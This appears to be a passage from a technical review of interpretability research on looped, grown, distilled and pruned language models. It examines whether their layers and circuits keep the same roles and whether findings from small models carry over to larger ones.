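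Frozen mixture-of-experts models had a further problem because their routers chose different experts when a block ran again. Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by repeating each layer separately with its experts fixed. But Huang and colleagues found that a model trained to loop lost accuracy when they stopped it from changing experts. Changing experts seems to help only if the model has learned to make use of it.

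### Models that grow by copying layers

Kapl and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models with their own grown models, whose middle layers are duplicated during training. All were 1.7-billion-parameter designs with 24 virtual layers.

The grown and looped models depended on their later layers more than the ordinary model did. They still changed their predictions near the end of the stack, and their residual streams grew more slowly. One layer in every four also directly used the output of most earlier layers. This fits the earlier evidence from Ouro 2.6B that copied layers can keep similar roles.

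Kapl and colleagues then repeated a four-layer block in the middle of the models without retraining them. In the grown models, this raised accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two. Most of the gain came from the first repetition, and repeating the block more than twice usually brought no further benefit. The ordinary model rarely improved. The grown models' layers are therefore better suited to repetition, presumably because they began as copies that had to work one after another.

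The ordinary model could learn to benefit from repetition. After final training with one extra pass through layers 9 to 12, it scored 12.6% on GSM8K, compared with 10.6% after the same training without the extra pass. A grown model's score rose from 13.3% to 17.4%. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method which grows a model by copying, then loops its middle block. The resulting model averaged 27.52 on 22 tasks, compared with 22.99 for an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute.

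Kapl and colleagues also swapped individual layers. The swaps degraded a model that looped only four layers, six times, much more than they did the grown or ordinary models. A looped model with its own prelude and coda was about as robust as those models. The layers within a loop can depend heavily on their order, so looping doesn't make them interchangeable.

### Reasoning and stored facts

Looping lets a model use its weights more times but adds no weights for storing facts. According to Jaggi's summary of the Ouro paper, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter in a synthetic memorisation test. At that rate, a billion parameters hold about 250 megabytes, whether the model runs them once or four times. Looping preserved or improved the models' ability to combine facts in multi-step questions. Kohli and colleagues' experiments suggest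 that this is because a second loop can look up a fact that the first loop showed to be relevant.

Kapl and colleagues' models show a similar contrast on ordinary tests, but only in part.

| Layers | Closed-book | Maths word problems | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| 12 separate | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| 12, looped twice | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| 4, then 4 looped four times, then 4 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
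| 24, grown | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |

Looping 12 layers raised the puzzle score but lowered the score on maths word problems, whereas Saunshi and colleagues' 12-layer model gained 7.6 points on maths. There is therefore good evidence that looping improves reasoning on short puzzles, but not that it improves maths in general.

Closed-book scores also depend on more than how much a model stores. Looping Saunshi and colleagues' four-layer model raised its score from 1.8 to 6.7 without adding weights. The model may have stored facts that it couldn't retrieve in a single pass. The placement of the loop also matters. Their version with four separate layers on each side of a looped block stored half as many layers as the 24-layer model but scored almost the same, 11.0 compared with 11.2.

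Separate weights can improve recall even if the layers have the same role. For example, two MLPs could both look up facts about people, with one storing facts about scientists and the other about musicians. They would compute different functions because they store different facts. Sharing weights can therefore hurt recall simply by leaving less room for facts.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed the weights of successive four-layer blocks towards one another. The blocks reached a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or higher. In the best version, the closed-book score rose from 11.2 to 12.5, maths from 29.3 to 36.4 and puzzles from 47.5 to 57.2, while perplexity hardly changed. The model improved on puzzles, as the looped models did, without losing facts. But two sets of weights of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by about 20%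 of their length, which leaves plenty of room for the blocks to store different facts. Replacing each group of matching layers with their average, without retraining, would show how much the model relies on those differences.

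## Distilled and pruned models as evidence about layers

Sharing weights leaves a model with fewer distinct layers but the same depth, while distillation and layer pruning usually reduce the depth. If the remaining layers did the same jobs as the original ones, researchers could study a six-layer model and apply what they learned to the twelve-layer original.

In distillation, engineers train a small model, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probability for every token, not only from its top choice. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give the standard method, which first divides each token's score fᵢ by a temperature T:

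pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. A higher temperature gives the less likely tokens more weight. Training reduces the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

Layer pruning permanently removes layers from a trained model. Engineers often retrain the remaining layers afterwards, sometimes with the original model as the teacher.

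### Same outputs, different computation

The distillation loss compares only outputs, so a student can match its teacher exactly and still respond differently to the same intervention on an intermediate state. Suppose a teacher computes 2x + 2 by adding 1 and then doubling, while its student doubles and then adds 2. Their outputs match for every input, so the loss is zero. For x = 3, the state after the first layer is 4 in the teacher and 6 in the student. Adding 1 to that state changes the teacher's output from 8 to 10 and the student's from 8 to 9.

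Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. A stand-in model and the original may each contain mechanisms that the other lacks. If researchers find no circuit for deception in a student, they can't conclude that the teacher has none.

### GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

Haskins and Adams compared the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with DistilGPT2, which has six layers and 82 million. The models had to continue number sequences hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the score of the correct next number minus the score of the last number given. It was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2, so both models favoured the correct number.

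To find each model's circuit, the set of components that performs the task, they ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time by replacing each one's activations with averages from scrambled sequences. They kept components whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. The table lists the main heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Job | GPT-2 head | Effect of ablation | DistilGPT2 head | Effect of ablation |
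|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find similar items | layer 1, head 5 | −27.8% | none found | – |
| Detect the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | −33.2% | layer 2, head 4 | −87.7% |
| Move them to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | −41.6% | layer 3, head 11 | −72.8% |
| Find the next number | layer 9, head 1 | −34.9% | layer 4, head 1 | −77.6% |

In each of the three matched pairs, the two heads have the same head number. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so this would happen by chance about once in 1,728 times. The likely reason is that DistilGPT2 started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) explain in *What Survives Distillation?* The matches are consistent with copies of layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. The student probably inherited these heads rather than relearning them by imitating the teacher's outputs.

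Layer copying may also explain why DistilGPT2 lacks GPT-2's head for similar items. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation dropped the head because it was not crucial, but the head is in GPT-2's layer 1, which was probably never copied to the student. They found no counterpart in DistilBERT, BERT's student, either. BERT's version of the head is also in layer 1, so the cause may be the same.

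GPT-2's MLP 8, which slightly favours the wrong answer, has no counterpart in DistilGPT2. GPT-2's MLPs 9 and 10 seem to have merged into DistilGPT2's MLP 4, which resembles both (similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, respectively). If MLP 4 began as a copy of MLP 9, training moved it towards MLP 10. However, these similarities would be weaker evidence if MLPs 9 and 10 were already alike in GPT-2.

Even when a head in the student closely matches one in the teacher, it can do a narrower job. For the GPT-2 head that finds the next number, the last number given was also among the output's top five tokens in 59% of examples. For the matching head in DistilGPT2, this was true in only 4%.

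### How much the student depends on each part

On average, ablating one component reduced the logit difference by 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2. Haskins and Adams conclude that DistilGPT2 is less robust because it has fewer backup components. That is plausible, but part of the gap comes from how the effect is measured. DistilGPT2 has half as many components, so each accounts for a larger share of the result on average, and the percentages are relative to a smaller starting logit difference. In absolute terms, ablating the head that moves numbers lowered the logit difference by about 2.5 in GPT-2 and 2.7 in DistilGPT2. The two models differed more when the head that detects numbers was ablated, with reductions of 2.0 and 3.3.

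The evidence is clearer in a larger pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron-4B. Minitron has 16 of Llama's 32 layers and was trained further by distillation, with Llama as the teacher. It did slightly better than Llama on the number sequences, with a logit difference of 4.87 against 4.18. Yet it was less tolerant of damage, as eight of its components each caused a drop of at least 20% when ablated, compared with two in Llama.

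### Two circuits with different fates

Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied the GPT-2 pair on two other tasks. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18" and must continue it with a number above 04. GPT-2 succeeded 94.0% of the time and DistilGPT2 87.3%. In GPT-2, the important comparison head was again layer 9, head 1. Its attention patterns had a correlation of 0.945 with those of layer 4, head 1 in DistilGPT2. The researchers did not trace the rest of the circuit.

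In the other task, the model has to predict who received something. For example, the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time, but DistilGPT2 was right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the names at random. DistilGPT2 may favour whichever name appears more often, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this.

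In GPT-2, "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. No head in DistilGPT2 seems to do this. One candidate's attention pattern correlated at 0.65 with a name mover's, but the candidate did not favour the correct name, so a similar pattern is evidently not enough to establish a similar role. Haskins and Adams had reported a loose counterpart for another name mover, based mainly on the shape of its attention pattern.

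Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its important steps fit into the student's depth. Two circuits are too few to test this, and both rely on late layers in GPT-2. The names circuit also uses heads in layers 8 and 10, which were probably not copied into DistilGPT2, so which layers are copied could matter as much as how many.

Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score to automate such comparisons. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component, multiplies their similarity by how closely their influence on the task matches, and averages the results. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.92 on the names task, although the student fails that task. Most components have little influence in either model, so they count as matching in influence and raise the average. If 95 of 100 components were similar and had no influence in either model, and the other five had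 nothing in common, the score would still be 0.95.

### The same heads with different inputs

Pruning can reverse an attention head's role without changing the head's own weights. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, selected by weight size, without retraining the model. All 26 heads of the names circuit remained, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. One name mover head put 60% of its attention on the wrong name and 12% on the right one after pruning.

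The head's role changed because the damaged MLPs gave it different states, as can happen between loops in a looped model. Checking which components survive compression therefore doesn't show whether they still do the same thing. Perplexity was also a poor guide. A model that had lost 30% of its heads at random had a higher perplexity than the model with damaged MLPs (140.1 versus 74.6) but did better on the names task, scoring 36.4%.

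Features can also survive when the model uses them differently. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on the original model worked about as well on a pruned version as one trained on the pruned model itself. This suggests that pruning preserves much of how the states encode features, but it doesn't establish that later layers still use those features in the same way.

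### Which abilities suffer first

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from language models without retraining. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points on a task that required looking up a stored value, while removing a later layer made almost no difference. A common-sense test also depended mainly on early layers. GSM8K word problems depended on middle and late layers as well as early ones, and in Qwen3-8B removing one middle or late layer lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in some cases.

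The apparent division between recall in early layers and reasoning in later ones may partly reflect how the tasks were scored. Song and colleagues scored the look-up task by the probabilities of possible answers and GSM8K by the solutions the model wrote. On MMLU, changing only the scoring, from probabilities to written answers, made the middle and late layers look much more important.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the pruned models on answers written by the originals. It tested them on arithmetic that needs only one token of output, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered only to 51.1% after training. Errors building up over a long text therefore can't fully explain the damage to multi-step answers. In one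 example, a pruned model correctly worked out that 32 chickens each lay 6 eggs a day, but gave the total as 364.

After the same kind of retraining, a pruned Llama kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, but only 63% on tests that require written answers, such as maths and code. Training directly on GSM8K problems raised Llama's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below the original's 79.3%, and Qwen's from 2.1% to 65.2%, still below the original's 89.4%.

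These results support the view that multi-step reasoning suffers before the ability to recognize a correct answer does. They are weaker evidence about recall, because choosing a fact from four options is easier than producing it. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, the largest drops came at different depths in different model families, so there is no one "reasoning layer" to protect.

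Much longer retraining may not repair the damage either. Minitron was trained on about 94 billion tokens after pruning, but its accuracy on the one-token arithmetic test was 13%, compared with 58% for the original Llama, and further fine-tuning did not restore it. The same model slightly outperformed Llama on number sequences, so a student that is a good substitute for its teacher on one simple task can be a poor one on another.

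### What retraining conceals

As with converted models, good performance after retraining doesn't show that a removed layer did nothing. If one layer adds 3 to a number and the next adds 5, retraining can make the first add 8 after the second is removed.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) observed such a shift in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained DistilBERT to label names in text, then removed the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. The labelling score (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts. These experiments removed neurons rather than layers, but retraining after layers are removed could shift functions between the remaining layers in the same way.

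Retraining can also change which layers seem expendable. *AutoPruner* (2026) compared the effects of removing either of two sets of eight layers from a robot-control model. Before retraining, the robot succeeded in 85.8% of trials without the first set and 13.8% without the second. After retraining, it did better without the second set than without the first. The scores before retraining measure how much the trained model relied on each set, while those after retraining measure how well the other layers can compensate.

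A comparison between a retrained model and its original also needs a control. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied a vision transformer with 70% of its weights pruned, using a fine-tuned copy of the intact model as the control. In 10 of 14 comparisons, fine-tuning the intact model changed its internal measures at least as much as pruning did. Without that control, researchers would have attributed changes to pruning that fine-tuning alone can cause.

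A model reshaped by training can still be informative about the original. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly cut connections from the circuit for one behaviour and trained a few added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. The circuits were smaller than those from the same search with frozen weights in 29 of 32 settings, so the training must have rerouted some of the computation. Even so, the reshaped circuits predicted the original model's mistakes better than frozen circuits of equal size in 10 of 11 settings. On the names task, 17 of the 24 remaining heads already had documented roles in GPT-2, so the circuit kept part of the original mechanism. The method could not guarantee this, because it matched only outputs.

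### Predicting what happens in the larger model

The most direct way to check a finding from a small model is to use it to predict the result of an experiment on the large one. Researchers would first measure what happens when they change a component of the small model. They would then choose the corresponding component of the large model by a rule fixed in advance and write down the effect they expect, including which tasks should stay unaffected. They would then make the same change there and compare the result with the effects of changing random components in the same layers.

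The GPT-2 pair shows why the prediction should include how much each head matters. From DistilGPT2 alone, one would correctly predict that the three shared heads matter for number sequences in GPT-2, but one would also predict that the head that detects numbers matters most and the one that moves them matters least. In GPT-2 that order is reversed, and a fourth head matters too. Haskins and Adams analysed both models, so they did not run this as a prediction.

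*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that companies should publish small counterparts of their closed models because interventions found in small models carry over reliably to the larger ones. Its main examples are steering vectors, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal state.

The evidence that directions transfer between models has become fairly strong. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's states to the other's. They used the map to translate a direction that makes the first model refuse requests, then added the translated direction to the second model's states. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, it had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and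 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while random directions had at most 1%. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters also worked in one with 70 billion. These results show that the two models' states represent refusal in corresponding ways, but not that corresponding layers computed it.

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing components. They scored the importance of every head and MLP in a small model and trained a matrix to convert those scores into predicted scores for a larger model of the same family. To test a prediction, they kept the normal activations of the highest-ranked components, replaced the others with activations from altered prompts, and measured how much of the large model's performance remained. The table gives results for multiple-choice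 questions, averaged over different numbers of components. The last column, calculated from the others, divides the transferred ranking's gain over a random ranking by the gain from analysing the large model directly.

| Small and large model | Random ranking | Transferred ranking | Direct analysis | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
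| Qwen, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The paper reports about 30% recovery for Qwen, but it divides by the direct result without subtracting what a random ranking achieves. The strong result in the first row is partly due to direct analysis doing poorly on that model. Matching components by relative depth, without training a matrix, did no better than chance.

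Shao and colleagues trained the matrix on the large model's responses to interventions, so their predictions did not come from the small model alone. In the strictest version, they left the test task out of training. For the 1B and 3B Llama models, the transferred rankings then averaged 0.44 over six tasks, compared with 0.38 for direct analysis. This is evidence that importance can carry over between models of similar size, but ranking components by importance doesn't show what any of them does. We found no study in which researchers predicted a layer's role from a distilled or pruned model and then tested that prediction by intervening in the original.
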